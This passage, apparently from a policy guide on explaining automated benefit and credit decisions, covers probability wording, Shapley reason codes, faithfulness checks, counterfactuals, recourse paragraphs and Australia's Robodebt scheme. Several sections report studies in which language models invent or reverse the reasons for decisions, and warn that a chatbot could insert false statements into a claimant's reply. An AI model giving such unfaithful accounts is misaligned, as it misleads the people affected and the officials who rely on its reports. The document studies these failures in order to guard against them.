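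The suspect's history also affected the wording. Some students read that police had previously charged the suspect with robbery or fraud but dropped the charges for lack of evidence. Although the estimate was still 20%, these students chose phrases that pointed less strongly towards innocence than those of students who had read no history. An official, or perhaps a language model, might change their wording in the same way after seeing an old, unproven allegation in a claimant's file, which is another reason to use a fixed sentence.

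Phrases can also suggest that the writer's view has changed. *Is guilt 'likely' or 'not certain'?* (Juanchich, Teigen and Villejoubert, 2010) reports that participants expected positive phrases when the probability of guilt had gone up and negative phrases when it had gone down. If a claimant's payslips reduce the agency's estimate from 75% to 50%, "it is no longer certain" sounds natural, but it wrongly suggests the agency was certain before.

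### Whether to give the recipient a probability at all

Honesty is a good reason to disclose a measured probability. Even among claimants with both the flag and the payroll record, about a quarter have not been overpaid. If the agency writes only "we think we have paid you too much", it withholds something that matters to everyone who receives the letter. A claimant with irregular shifts may not remember what they earned in May and may accept the agency's figure because it sounds authoritative. Rathi and colleagues note that people in the geography experiment tended to rely on plain AI statements even more than on emphatically confident ones, so leaving out the doubt may be the most persuasive choice.

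A number is also much easier for the claimant to challenge than "likely". An adviser could ask how many cases the agency checked, how long ago, and whether the same rate holds for people with irregular hours. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also cite evidence that most people would rather receive numbers than words.

But many people will misread the number. A claimant could read "75%" as the share of the benefit that the agency wants back, the chance of losing an appeal or even the chance of fraud, which is far lower. Ben-Moshe, Levinstein and Livengood argue in *Probability and informed consent* that a bare number is often not enough for patients, and that doctors generally have to explain how to interpret it and how good the evidence behind it is. A benefits letter has less room for this than a consultation, and the claimant cannot interrupt to ask a question.

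The number may also lead people to make bad decisions. A claimant who knows that the payroll record is right might read "75%" as a 1 in 4 chance of winning, keep receiving the full benefit during an appeal, and then have to repay it. A claimant who was matched to someone else's record might see the same figure and give up, even though their payslips could settle the matter. The agency's 75% is based on what the agency knows, so it is not the right figure for a claimant who has better evidence.

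There is also a legal objection to giving a percentage in a final decision. Once a civil tribunal finds it more likely than not that the claimant earned the extra £200, it normally treats this as true and does not reduce the debt by a quarter to reflect its remaining doubt. A percentage could make a claimant wonder whether the agency has really decided. It might also suggest that any figure above 50% is enough, when the agency still has to consider the evidence in the particular case.

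This objection is weaker than it looks, because the legal standard governs what the agency may decide and still allows it to disclose its doubts. The objection does suggest that the choice between words and numbers should depend on the stage of the case. When an agency is asking a question or making a provisional finding, the claimant's reply can still change the result, so a measured figure is useful if the agency can explain in a sentence or two which cases it describes. In a final decision, the agency would usually do better to explain which evidence it accepted and why. It can publish its error rates separately and give them to anyone who appeals.

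If the agency has never measured the probability, it can describe the evidence, as it would in a discrepancy notice. It should not use "likely" in place of the missing number.

### Three versions for the invented case

Suppose the agency has the flag and the payroll record, and has found that about 3 in 4 such claims contain an overpayment. The letter has already given both wage figures and made clear that the finding is provisional. The agency could then add any of these:

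An agency might write to a claimant, "It is possible that we have paid you too much." A claimant who takes "possible" literally will underestimate the evidence and may put the letter aside. One who takes it as tact will probably think the agency is already sure. The agency cannot tell which way a claimant will read it.

**"There is a 75% chance that we have paid you too much"** conveys the strength of the evidence much better. But it sounds as if the agency has calculated something about this particular claimant, and some readers will still take it as a polite way of saying that they have been overpaid. It also doesn't mention that a payslip could change the figure completely.

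**"We have checked other claims where a payroll record showed higher wages, as it does here. We had paid too much in about 3 out of 4 of them, and the right amount in about 1 out of 4. We do not yet know which is true of your claim."** This wording is longer, and some readers will remember only the "3 out of 4". The figure must come from claims that the agency had flagged in the same way, or it will be wrong. But the wording makes clear that the figure describes other people's claims, and that the agency has been mistaken about some of them. That gives a claimant whose payslips match the wages they declared a good reason to send them in.

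## Giving reasons that match how the judgment was made

A claimant who reads that the agency was wrong about 1 in 4 similar claims still has to work out whether it was wrong about theirs. They need the agency's reasons to do that, and the reasons have to be *faithful*, meaning that they produced the judgment. A reason can be true of the claimant and still be unfaithful if the agency acted on something else.

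In the invented benefits case, irregular wages led to the flag, but the agency later cut the claimant's payment because of the payroll record. A language model that finds both reasons in the file might wrongly write that the agency cut the payment because of the irregular wages.

### From a score to a list of reasons

A complex scoring model produces a number without any reasons, so analysts use a second method to assign each input a share of the number. The most common such method uses *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory.

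Suppose the statistical model scores claims from 0 to 100 and flags those above 50. A typical unflagged claim scores 20 and this one scores 65. Unlike the typical claimant, this one has wages that vary from month to month, has a new employer, and sent one declaration late. The analysts start with the typical claim, change these facts one at a time to match the claimant's, and note how far the score moves. On their own, irregular wages add 10 points and a new employer adds 4, but together they add 34. The late declaration adds 11 regardless of the other two.

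How much a fact adds therefore depends on which facts the analysts have already switched. Its Shapley value is the average over every possible order:

value of a fact = average of (score just after switching it − score just before)

| Order of switching | Irregular wages | New employer | Late declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages, employer, declaration | 10 | 24 | 11 |
| Wages, declaration, employer | 10 | 24 | 11 |
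| Declaration, wages, employer | 10 | 24 | 11 |
| Employer, wages, declaration | 30 | 4 | 11 |
| Employer, declaration, wages | 30 | 4 | 11 |
| Declaration, employer, wages | 30 | 4 | 11 |
| **Average** | **20** | **14** | **11** |

The averages add up to 45, the difference between 20 and 65. The agency can then take the largest averages and look up the *reason code* for each, a standard entry with a prepared sentence such as "The wages you declare vary from month to month."

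Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed this procedure for credit refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). American lenders are allowed to use other methods. For example, the CFPB commentary also accepts naming the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed.

The arithmetic is exact, but the analysts choose what to compare the claim with. If they compared it with a typical claim from someone who also has irregular wages, irregular wages would contribute nothing, and the new employer would rise from 14 points to 24 and top the list. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that lenders should compare a refused applicant with someone close to the approval line, because the applicant wants to know where they fell short.

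Analysts also choose how to group the inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large contribution from the group doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use.

Splitting a joint effect between factors can leave an important factor out of the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy card use together raise the risk score by 4, though neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the applications. Yet if the card-use figure was a mistake, correcting it would lower the score by 4, more than correcting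 either listed factor, and the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking facts by the effect of changing each one alone fails when either of two bad facts is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing only one makes no difference, so neither would appear as a reason.

A list of reasons can describe the model accurately and still mislead readers about the person. In the credit model from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), a past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs. The lender's own loan grade, which already reflected past defaults, ranked second. A refused applicant would read about the grade and might never learn that an old default had contributed to it.

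### When explanation methods disagree

LIME is a well-known alternative to SHAP, the usual software for Shapley values. LIME makes small changes to a case, records the model's score each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. The two methods often produce different reasons for the same score.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used tools that explain a model's predictions, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants and loan applicants. The methods disagreed more about the loans, possibly because the loan data had 20 inputs and the defendant data had seven. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a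 favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Pratama and Tseng found that, across many applicants, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors but only one of their top three. Owning a home, the top factor under LIME, ranked eleventh under SHAP. On a German credit data set, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found only six top factors in common. A refusal letter usually has room for only a few reasons, and the methods differ most on the top few factors.

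Changing the model can also change the reasons, even if accuracy stays the same. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) trained several accurate credit models on data from a known formula. In the formula, the use of available credit counted more than missed payments (25 against 24). The explanation of one model reversed that order (22.7 against 22.9). The gap is tiny, but a letter that gave only the more important of the two would have named missed payments instead of credit use.

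Attribution can still be useful. The American research organisation FinRegLab (2023) found that some tools reliably identify the features that matter for regulatory purposes, even in complex lending models.

Some of the disagreement arises because "the reason" can mean a factor the judgment depended on or a factor that was enough to cause it. In the invented case, removing the irregular wages would lower the score from 65 to 35, so the flag depended on them. But irregular wages alone would give a score of only 30, which is not enough to cause the flag. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests based on these two meanings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

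An agency should therefore choose its method and comparison before it sees the case, and record both. Otherwise it could try several and send whichever list of reasons was hardest to dispute. It should also avoid phrases like "the main reason" unless the ranking stays the same under other reasonable methods and comparisons.

### Reasons that a language model makes up

A language model can explain its own judgment or put another system's result into words.

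When an AI system explains its own judgment, it usually generates the reasons from the case and from what explanations of such decisions normally look like, not from a record of the computation that produced its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says such explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection, and warns that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, fabrication or a tendency to please the user.

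*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that explanations from every model it tested helped others predict what that model would do in related cases. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The explanations therefore contain real information about how a model decides. But most of the wrong predictions stayed wrong, and an explanation that improves predictions on average may still be wrong about one claimant.

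Some invented reasons are easy to detect because they cite information the model never had. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues asked four small open models to approve or refuse real American mortgage applications and choose reasons from a standard list. The applications contained no credit history, but one model, adapted for finance, still gave credit history as a reason in about half of its refusals in some groups. It did so more often when the researchers placed the same applicant in a mostly Black neighbourhood in Georgia than in a mostly White one (52.6% against 45.9%).

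The models' reasons also matched the original lenders' poorly. The overlap, measured as shared reasons divided by all the reasons either side gave, averaged between 0.21 and 0.40. This shows that a lender could not safely ask such a model to guess why an underwriter had refused someone. It doesn't prove that the models misreported their own reasons, since they made their own decisions.

Telling the models to be fair sometimes made their reasons vaguer and harder for applicants to act on. After such an instruction, one model gave "Other" as a reason in 68.1% of refusals for mostly Black neighbourhoods in Illinois, compared with 41.7% for matched White ones.

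Explaining another system's score should be easier for a model, because it receives the attributions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five models on 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, work and education. Each model received the person's details and the three inputs with the largest Shapley values, and wrote an explanation for that person. The researchers checked whether the explanation gave the correct direction for each input (for or against the person) and put the three in the right order.

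| Model | Direction correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Even at the best error rate, 1.4% per factor, as many as 4 of every 100 letters could contain a reversed reason, because each text has three factors.

Most of the errors in direction were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call "plausible falsehoods". The model presented a fact that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal, usually because that sounded more natural. The pressure to do this was strongest when none of the three factors supported the decision. In those cases, two models told students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini told some employees who had received outside job offers that they had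 received few, and suggested that this showed a lack of confidence.

These errors were more common for women. In the employment data, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important factor for 70% of men but only 37% of women, because it misread short work experience, which was more common among the women. Hiding each person's sex did not solve this, since the error came from the work history.

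Pratama and Tseng describe a single case with a much smaller model. An applicant earning $92,000 had asked to borrow the same amount, and the size of the loan was by far the largest factor in a predicted default risk of 94%. The model's explanation left out the loan size and cited the applicant's age, income and business plans as reasons for the risk, though all three had lowered it. One case cannot show how often this happens, but telling the model in the prompt to use the listed factors did not prevent it here.

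### Rewording recorded reasons without adding to them

The practical rule is that the writer receives the recorded grounds and may reword them but not add to them. An agency could apply it in four steps:

1. The official or scoring system records each ground, with its value, source and date.
2. The office software gives the language model those grounds and nothing else about the person that it could turn into a reason.
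3. The language model rewrites them in plain language.
4. A separate check compares the draft with the record, and the agency sends a fixed template if the draft fails.

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks for text based on attributions: every factor in the text must be on the attribution list, its direction must match the list, and the text must include the largest factor. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the draft, compares them with the original table, and returns any errors for correction.

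If the record contains no reason for the decision, the language model should return the case to an official. Asking it to write a letter anyway recreates the conditions in which the students were told of invented failings.

The writer must not leave out grounds either. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family who apply for American public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home they could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies them. A model truthfully told them that their assets were over the limit but didn't mention the home, which would still disqualify them if they reduced their assets and applied again.

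Arunkumar V tested 20 models on rules for food aid, housing, student aid and computer access. When several independent rules led to a refusal, the leading commercial models named enough of the reasons 92–99% of the time, meaning that changing the facts they named would reverse the refusal. Small open models did so 23–70% of the time. With four or more reasons, even the leading models averaged 84%. Three small models averaged 95% when the prompt supplied every reason.

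The regulators' advice that more than four reasons are unlikely to help makes sense for a credit score with dozens of small influences, but not when an applicant fails five separate conditions for a benefit. A letter that cannot list every reason should at least mention that there are others.

Even when this rule is followed, rewording can add an accusation, and the record itself may be wrong or incomplete. If a Canadian officer did copy another applicant's job duties into Kémy Adé's file, her refusal letter would have passed a check against that file. An official may also decide for one reason and then record a different, respectable one, and comparing the letter with the record would not reveal this.

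### Explaining what would have changed the result

A *counterfactual* reason describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "If your income had been £2,000 higher, we would have approved the loan." People find such reasons easy to understand, and the EU's Court of Justice has suggested that one may be enough to explain an automated decision. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) points out that a counterfactual explains a decision, whereas an attribution explains a score.

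In the invented case, the late declaration added 11 points, so it belongs on a list of contributions. But without it the claim would still have scored 54, above the cut-off of 50, so it would be false to tell the claimant, "If you had sent every declaration on time, we would not have checked your claim."

A true counterfactual can still be useless if the person can't act on it. *Monetizing Explainable AI* contrasts a job applicant who could learn a programming language with one who would need a different native language. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) offers a test for this problem, which measures how many refused loan applicants could get a different result by changing the factor the lender named.

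The named change may also affect other inputs. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) warns that advice can be poor or impossible to follow if it ignores how the inputs affect one another. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, and the applicant moves to a better-paid job. They have now spent less time with their current employer, which may lower their score. The lender may also have changed its model by then. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) notes that most methods for generating such advice assume the model stays the same.

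Language models are poor at working out these changes unaided. Arunkumar V asked three small models to tell people what would need to change, then ran the suggestions through the rules. More than 80% of the answers contained a usable suggestion, but following it reversed the refusal only 17–21% of the time. An agency should calculate the change with the program that made the decision, then test the final wording against that program. Sometimes no change within the person's control would help, and the letter should then make that clear.

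A careless counterfactual could encourage a false declaration. Suppose the claimant declared £1,000 for May and the payroll record shows £1,200. "If you had declared £1,200, we would not have reduced your payment" is wrong, because the benefit falls as declared wages rise. It might also tempt someone who earned £1,000 to declare money they never received. "If the payroll record had shown £1,000, we would not have reduced your payment" is better, because it directs the claimant to the payroll figure, which they may need to correct.

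### Reason sentences for the invented case

The agency has decided to pay £100 a month less and needs a sentence that explains why.

| Draft reason | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "There is an earnings discrepancy on your claim." | True, but only a category. The claimant cannot tell which month, whose figures or how large a difference. |
| "Your wages vary from month to month." | Unfaithful. This helped to trigger the flag, but it is not why the agency cut the payment. |
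| "On 10 June we received a payroll record from Harbour Café. It shows wages of £1,200 for May, before tax. You declared £1,000." | Faithful and specific. The claimant can compare it with a payslip, and will notice at once if they never worked there. |
| "You declared less than you earned to keep your benefit higher." | An invented motive. Nothing in the file shows what the claimant intended. |

The third sentence is the longest, but each detail gives the claimant something to check. The words "before tax" may reveal that they declared take-home pay, and the date shows whether the agency had the record before an earlier phone call.

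### How much detail to withhold

Agencies have reason to withhold some detail, because fraudsters who learn how a control works can avoid it. Someone who knew that the model gave extra points for irregular wages could report the same false amount every month. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes this tension between useful explanations and the need to keep a model hidden.

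The objection is much stronger for the model's weights and cut-offs than for the facts of a case. A claimant who learns that the agency holds a payroll record for May learns little that would help them cheat, and knowing that the agency receives such records may well discourage them from trying. A claimant who learns that the agency ignores differences below £150 could exploit this every month. The agency can therefore disclose the record and keep the threshold secret.

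Arunkumar V makes a similar distinction between computer security and benefits. Listing every reason for blocking access to a system may help an attacker probe it, but an applicant who hears only one of three reasons may correct it, reapply and be rejected again. This distinction is a judgment about harms and doesn't measure how much cheating disclosure causes. An agency that finds people exploiting a particular detail has a good case for withholding that detail, but not for replacing all its reasons with "our checks".

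Privacy can be a harder problem. If the payroll record belongs to a cousin with a similar name, the letter reveals the cousin's earnings to the claimant. But without the employer and the amount, the claimant might never recognise the mistake. As a reasonable compromise, the agency could compare dates of birth and other identifiers first, then give the employer, month and amount but leave out the address and identity numbers.

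A tip from a neighbour or former partner needs more care, because naming the source could put them in danger. If the tip only prompted the agency to look for a payroll record, and the record alone justifies the decision, the agency can cite the record as its reason. If the decision depends on the tip, the claimant needs to know what the informant alleged and when it supposedly happened, but usually not who the informant is. In a small workplace, even those details may identify the informant, in which case the agency may have to find other evidence or drop the allegation.

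If the agency does withhold something, it should tell the claimant that it has. It should not substitute a safer-sounding reason, because the claimant would then spend the time before the deadline collecting evidence against something the agency never relied on.

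## Telling the recipient how to challenge the judgment

A claimant who knows the agency's reasons still has to decide how to respond, often within a few weeks. "You have the right to appeal" doesn't help much, because the claimant also needs to know whom to contact, what to send and whether the money will stop in the meantime.

### What to include and in what order

A usable explanation of how to challenge a judgment covers seven things. Other orders could work, but this list starts with the information whose absence could hurt the claimant soonest.

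1. **What happens next, and when.** The agency gives the date of any change and explains what it will do if it hears nothing.
2. **What to do first.** This should be a single action, such as checking one payslip. A claimant who gets five options at once may start with the slowest.
3. **Which evidence would change the result.** "Your payslip for May" is much more useful than "supporting documents". The agency should also name an acceptable substitute.
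4. **Who must prove what.** A claimant who never worked for an employer has no payslip to prove it, so the agency should offer to check with the employer itself.
5. **Whether payment continues meanwhile.** This includes any earlier deadline for keeping the payment and the risk of having to repay it.
6. **How to reach a person.** The number should lead to someone who can open the file. In a long letter it belongs on the first page.
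7. **Where to get free help.** The adviser should be independent of the agency.

Ordinary software should insert the dates, numbers and addresses, just as it inserts the probability sentence. The language model can help match the evidence to the grounds, because that matching varies from case to case.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) pursued hundreds of thousands of people for benefit debts without giving many of them most of this information. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes.

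DHS had compared tax records with declared earnings for years. Staff used to select about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact the recipients and, if necessary, ask their employers for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with minimal staff time. DHS stopped questioning employers and left recipients to disprove the tax figures.

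Those figures were totals for a year or whatever period the employer had reported, but the benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight. If a recipient didn't reply or couldn't explain a discrepancy, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights. As in Michigan, this could make people appear to have been earning while they were unemployed.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes several such cases, which Glenn investigated as Australia's acting ombudsman. A woman he calls Ms H left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits. The tax data showed her in that job for the whole year, so DHS demanded A$5,874.53. She could not get payslips because the business had changed hands several times, so she sent bank statements and her employment contract. DHS mistakenly wrote that she didn't need to do anything more. Eight days later,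 a debt collector told her to pay immediately. DHS eventually reduced the debt to zero. It had had the date she left on file since December 2010, when the employer confirmed it.

DHS's first letters told people to go online and "confirm" their income. Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed a correct annual total. DHS averaged it and billed him A$3,777.43, although he said he had claimed only when he had no work. His debt later fell to zero. The Commission found that DHS had not warned people that it would use their answers this way, and that its debt notices did not explain the calculation.

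People who wanted to ask about a Robodebt letter had trouble reaching anyone. Until 20 January 2017, the initial letters left out the number of the helpline that dealt with these cases. DHS employees had used "behavioural insights" and omitted it deliberately to force people to respond online. DHS then printed the number in bold on the first page, but a month later moved it to the back in ordinary type. Glenn recommended returning it to the first page. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that recipients often could not settle the matter at an office either.

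DHS asked people for details of earnings from up to five years earlier, though its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. It also wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so DHS had reason to expect to calculate most debts by averaging. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. It also added a 10% penalty to many debts without evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income.

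In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel A$1.751 billion in debts. Holmes wrote that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Coade (2023) quotes the prime minister reading out her finding that some people had taken their own lives because of the despair the scheme caused.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the benefits agency explain its processes in plain language, avoid wording that adds to the shame of receiving benefits, and let people choose between online, telephone and in-person contact. It also recommends that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to a review, and that the agency not pursue a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows this. The Australian Government accepted all the Commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

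### What better letters could have fixed

The central fault in Robodebt was how it calculated debts, so even if DHS had written clear letters, it would still have been demanding money without a legal basis. In 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income, and the Federal Court made a similar declaration.

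The poor letters did cause some harm of their own. Ms D, another person in Glenn's report, had payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out how to enter fortnightly earnings on the website. DHS billed her A$2,203.24, then reduced this to A$332.21 when a specialist used the payslips. Clear instructions at the start would probably have spared her most of the bill.

But improving the letters may also have helped the scheme survive. Glenn recommended that DHS explain averaging and warn that it could be inaccurate. He also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", and he did not question in his report whether the law allowed averaging. The Commission criticised this omission and found that ministers and officials later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. DHS improved its letters in early 2017, then continued averaging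 for more than two and a half years.

Successful appeals did not stop it either. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals cancelled several debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS complied in each case but otherwise ignored the rulings, which were not published. When one recipient went to court in 2019, DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

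An agency should record why appeals succeed as well as how many do. If several people win because the same kind of payroll record is unreliable, the agency should stop relying on such records and reopen the cases of people who were judged on them but never appealed.

### Why successful appeals do not give the error rate

Few people appeal, even when most appeals succeed. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance that mainly covers older Americans, insurers often require approval before treatment. KFF, an American health-policy research organisation, reports that they wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

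Of every 1,000 refusals, only about 117 led to an appeal and about 96 to a reversal, so the reversal rate of about four in five applies only to refusals that were appealed. Nobody reconsidered the other 883. The share of all refusals that deserved reversal could be anywhere from about 10%, if all of those 883 were right, to about 98%, if all were wrong, and the appeal figures cannot narrow this range. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake at the time, because the doctor may have sent new records with the appeal.

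KFF found that patients with US insurance plans sold through HealthCare.gov appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the appealed decisions. These insurers were reviewing bills, often for treatment the patient had already received, and a different set of people chose to appeal, so the lower success rate does not show that the insurers made fewer mistakes.

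Some people who appeal are more confident that they are right than those who don't, while others have better records, a helpful doctor or more time. Holmes observed that before Robodebt recipients could seek a review, they needed confidence and some understanding of what had happened, and that DHS's documents made that understanding almost impossible.

Michigan is unusual because figures exist for both people who appealed and people who did not. Only 8% of appeals there upheld the fraud finding, while the state's review reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals overstated the error rate, though it was also very high among people who had not appealed.

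The success rate can even fall when a letter improves. In the invented case, 965 people have both a flag and a payroll mismatch, and the agency has overpaid 720 of them. Suppose the agency first sends a confusing letter and later a clear one, and that every appeal reaches the right result.

| | Confusing letter | Clear letter |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by people the agency is wrong about | 98 of 245 | 196 of 245 |
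| Appeals by people it has overpaid | 36 of 720 | 144 of 720 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 73% | 58% |
| Mistakes that remain | 147 | 49 |

The agency is wrong about 25% of these people in both columns. The clear letter led to twice as many corrected mistakes, but also to 108 more hopeless appeals, which took staff time. A manager who looked only at the success rate might conclude only that the letter had encouraged hopeless appeals. Any random check of the agency's decisions should therefore include people who never replied.

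In Australia, about 20% of the people DHS contacted about a discrepancy turned out to have no debt. Glenn rightly objected to calling this an error rate, because the first letter only asked for an explanation. But nobody could tell from this figure how many people had received a wrong debt based on averaged income and never challenged it.

### Whether clearer notices get more responses

Redesigning an official notice can change what people do. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied the form that New York City police give people accused of minor offences. A new version made the court date and the consequences of missing it easier to find. People who received the new form missed court 13% less often. In a separate randomised trial, text-message reminders reduced missed appearances by 21%. Many people who miss a hearing have apparently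 forgotten it or misunderstood the form.

In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) report a trial they ran with the US tax authority. They sent different versions of a second letter to 35,050 people who had not claimed a tax credit after the first letter. More people claimed when the letter was simpler or showed the size of the benefit more prominently. Attempts to reduce the stigma of claiming did not increase claims.

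Neither trial measured appeals. The tax letter offered people money, which is a more pleasant reason to reply than a threatened cut, and attending a hearing on a fixed date is simpler than assembling evidence for an appeal. The results support putting the date, the first action and the amount at stake where readers will see them, but they don't show how many more claimants would challenge a wrong decision. DHS tested its redesigned Robodebt system with 26 customers, enough to find confusing passages but far too few to measure a change in response rates.

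### When the recipient uses AI too

Recipients can also use a language model to understand a letter or to answer it, and the best evidence is about answering. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints about financial companies that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between March 2015 and March 2024. Using commercial software that detects AI-written text, they classed almost none as probably AI-written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and 9.8% by March 2024. Adoption was initially fastest in areas where more residents spoke a language other than English at home.

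After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably human-written. People who use AI may differ in other ways, so the researchers also estimated its effect by predicting AI use from neighbourhood internet access and the share of residents who spoke another language at home. After adjusting for income, education and the content of the complaint, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

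The estimate depends on the assumption that those two neighbourhood features affect relief only through AI use. Neither feature predicted relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, which is reassuring but cannot rule out a connection that arose later. The data also cannot show whether AI prompted complaints from people who would otherwise have given up.

Shin and colleagues therefore ran three experiments with 1,010 people, who imagined handling complaints. Participants read some real complaints as written and others that ChatGPT had edited for style without changing the facts. On a seven-point scale, they rated themselves about 0.3 points more likely to compensate the edited complaints in the first two experiments. The difference was 0.17 in the third, which used new complaints and kept both versions about the same length. Participants in the second and third experiments had worked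 in finance, but none of them paid out real money.

The researchers also found that people who would otherwise have been less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI, and they call it an "equalizer". This helps people who struggle with formal English, but it also suggests that companies respond to how well a complaint is written, when the same facts should get the same answer. The researchers suggest that regulators offer AI help on their complaint forms and check whether companies treat similar complaints alike. A benefits agency could also reduce the advantage of polished writing by asking for the month, the employer and the pay before tax instead of a general explanation.

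These results come from complaints to companies during ChatGPT's first 16 months. Models have improved greatly since, but officials may have become more suspicious of AI-written letters. There is less evidence on AI as a reading aid. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority ran two pilots in which language models helped consumers with financial information. Its *Money Talks* (2025) reports that people seemed keen on some kind of automated support, but that the way a firm introduces it matters.

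A chatbot that helps a claimant reply can have the same problem as the agency's drafting model. If the letter leaves out the grounds and the deadline, the chatbot may invent plausible ones. It may also try to strengthen the reply with a false statement, such as an account of a conversation with the employer that never happened, which the claimant then signs. Agencies can reduce the first risk by putting the essential facts in the letter instead of behind a login.

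### The recourse paragraph for the invented case

The agency has explained that it is relying on a record from Harbour Café showing wages of £1,200 for May, before tax, when the claimant declared £1,000. Suppose the scheme lets people keep their present payment if they ask for a review before the cut begins, and otherwise gives them until 12 August. The agency could write:

> We will pay you £100 a month less from 1 July unless you ask for a review before then. Please check the pay before tax on your May payslip. If it is £1,000, or if you did not work at Harbour Café, call us on the number at the top of this page. The person who answers can see your file. If it is £1,200, a review is unlikely to change our decision, but call us if your wages have changed since May. You can send us a photo of the payslip or, if you do not have one, a bank statement that shows your wages. If you have neither,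 tell us and we will ask the employer. You do not have to prove that you never worked there, because we have to show that the record is correct and is about you. If you ask for a review before 1 July, we will keep paying you the same amount until we decide, but you may have to pay back the extra £100 a month if we decide against you. You can also ask between 1 July and 12 August, but we will pay you the lower amount while you wait. Riverside Advice Centre, which is independent of us, can help you for free. Its number is also at the top of this page.

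This is much longer than "You have the right to appeal", and an agency might reasonably put the last two paragraphs under a heading so hurried readers can find them. The sentence about a £1,200 payslip may discourage a few people who have another good argument, but it could save many others from running up a debt during a review they are likely to lose. A bank statement shows pay after tax, so staff would have to work back to the figure before tax.

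The agency can make the promises about proof and continued payment only if they are true under its rules. If the law requires the claimant to disprove the record, the letter has to make that clear, and the offer to contact the employer matters even more.

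## Setting the tone for people who may be vulnerable

An agency could include that recourse paragraph and still treat the claimant as a liar. "You failed to declare your earnings" and "A payroll record shows higher wages than you declared" can both introduce the same £100 cut, with the same deadline and phone number. Either letter will worry someone who needs the money. To measure how much harm the accusation adds, researchers have to give similar people the same bad news in different words. The best evidence of this kind comes from tax offices, which send huge numbers of reminders and can see who responds.

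### A kinder tax reminder

In an experiment, the Australian Taxation Office sent small-business owners who had missed the deadline for a quarterly tax form one of three reminders, chosen at random. The standard letter stated that the form was overdue and mentioned penalties and interest. The second version added an explanation of why the office collects tax and imposes penalties. In the third, the office kept the warning about penalties but added a section headed "We believe in your honesty", where it accepted that people might have good reasons for being late. It also acknowledged that times can be difficult and expressed regret for any hardship the penalties might cause.

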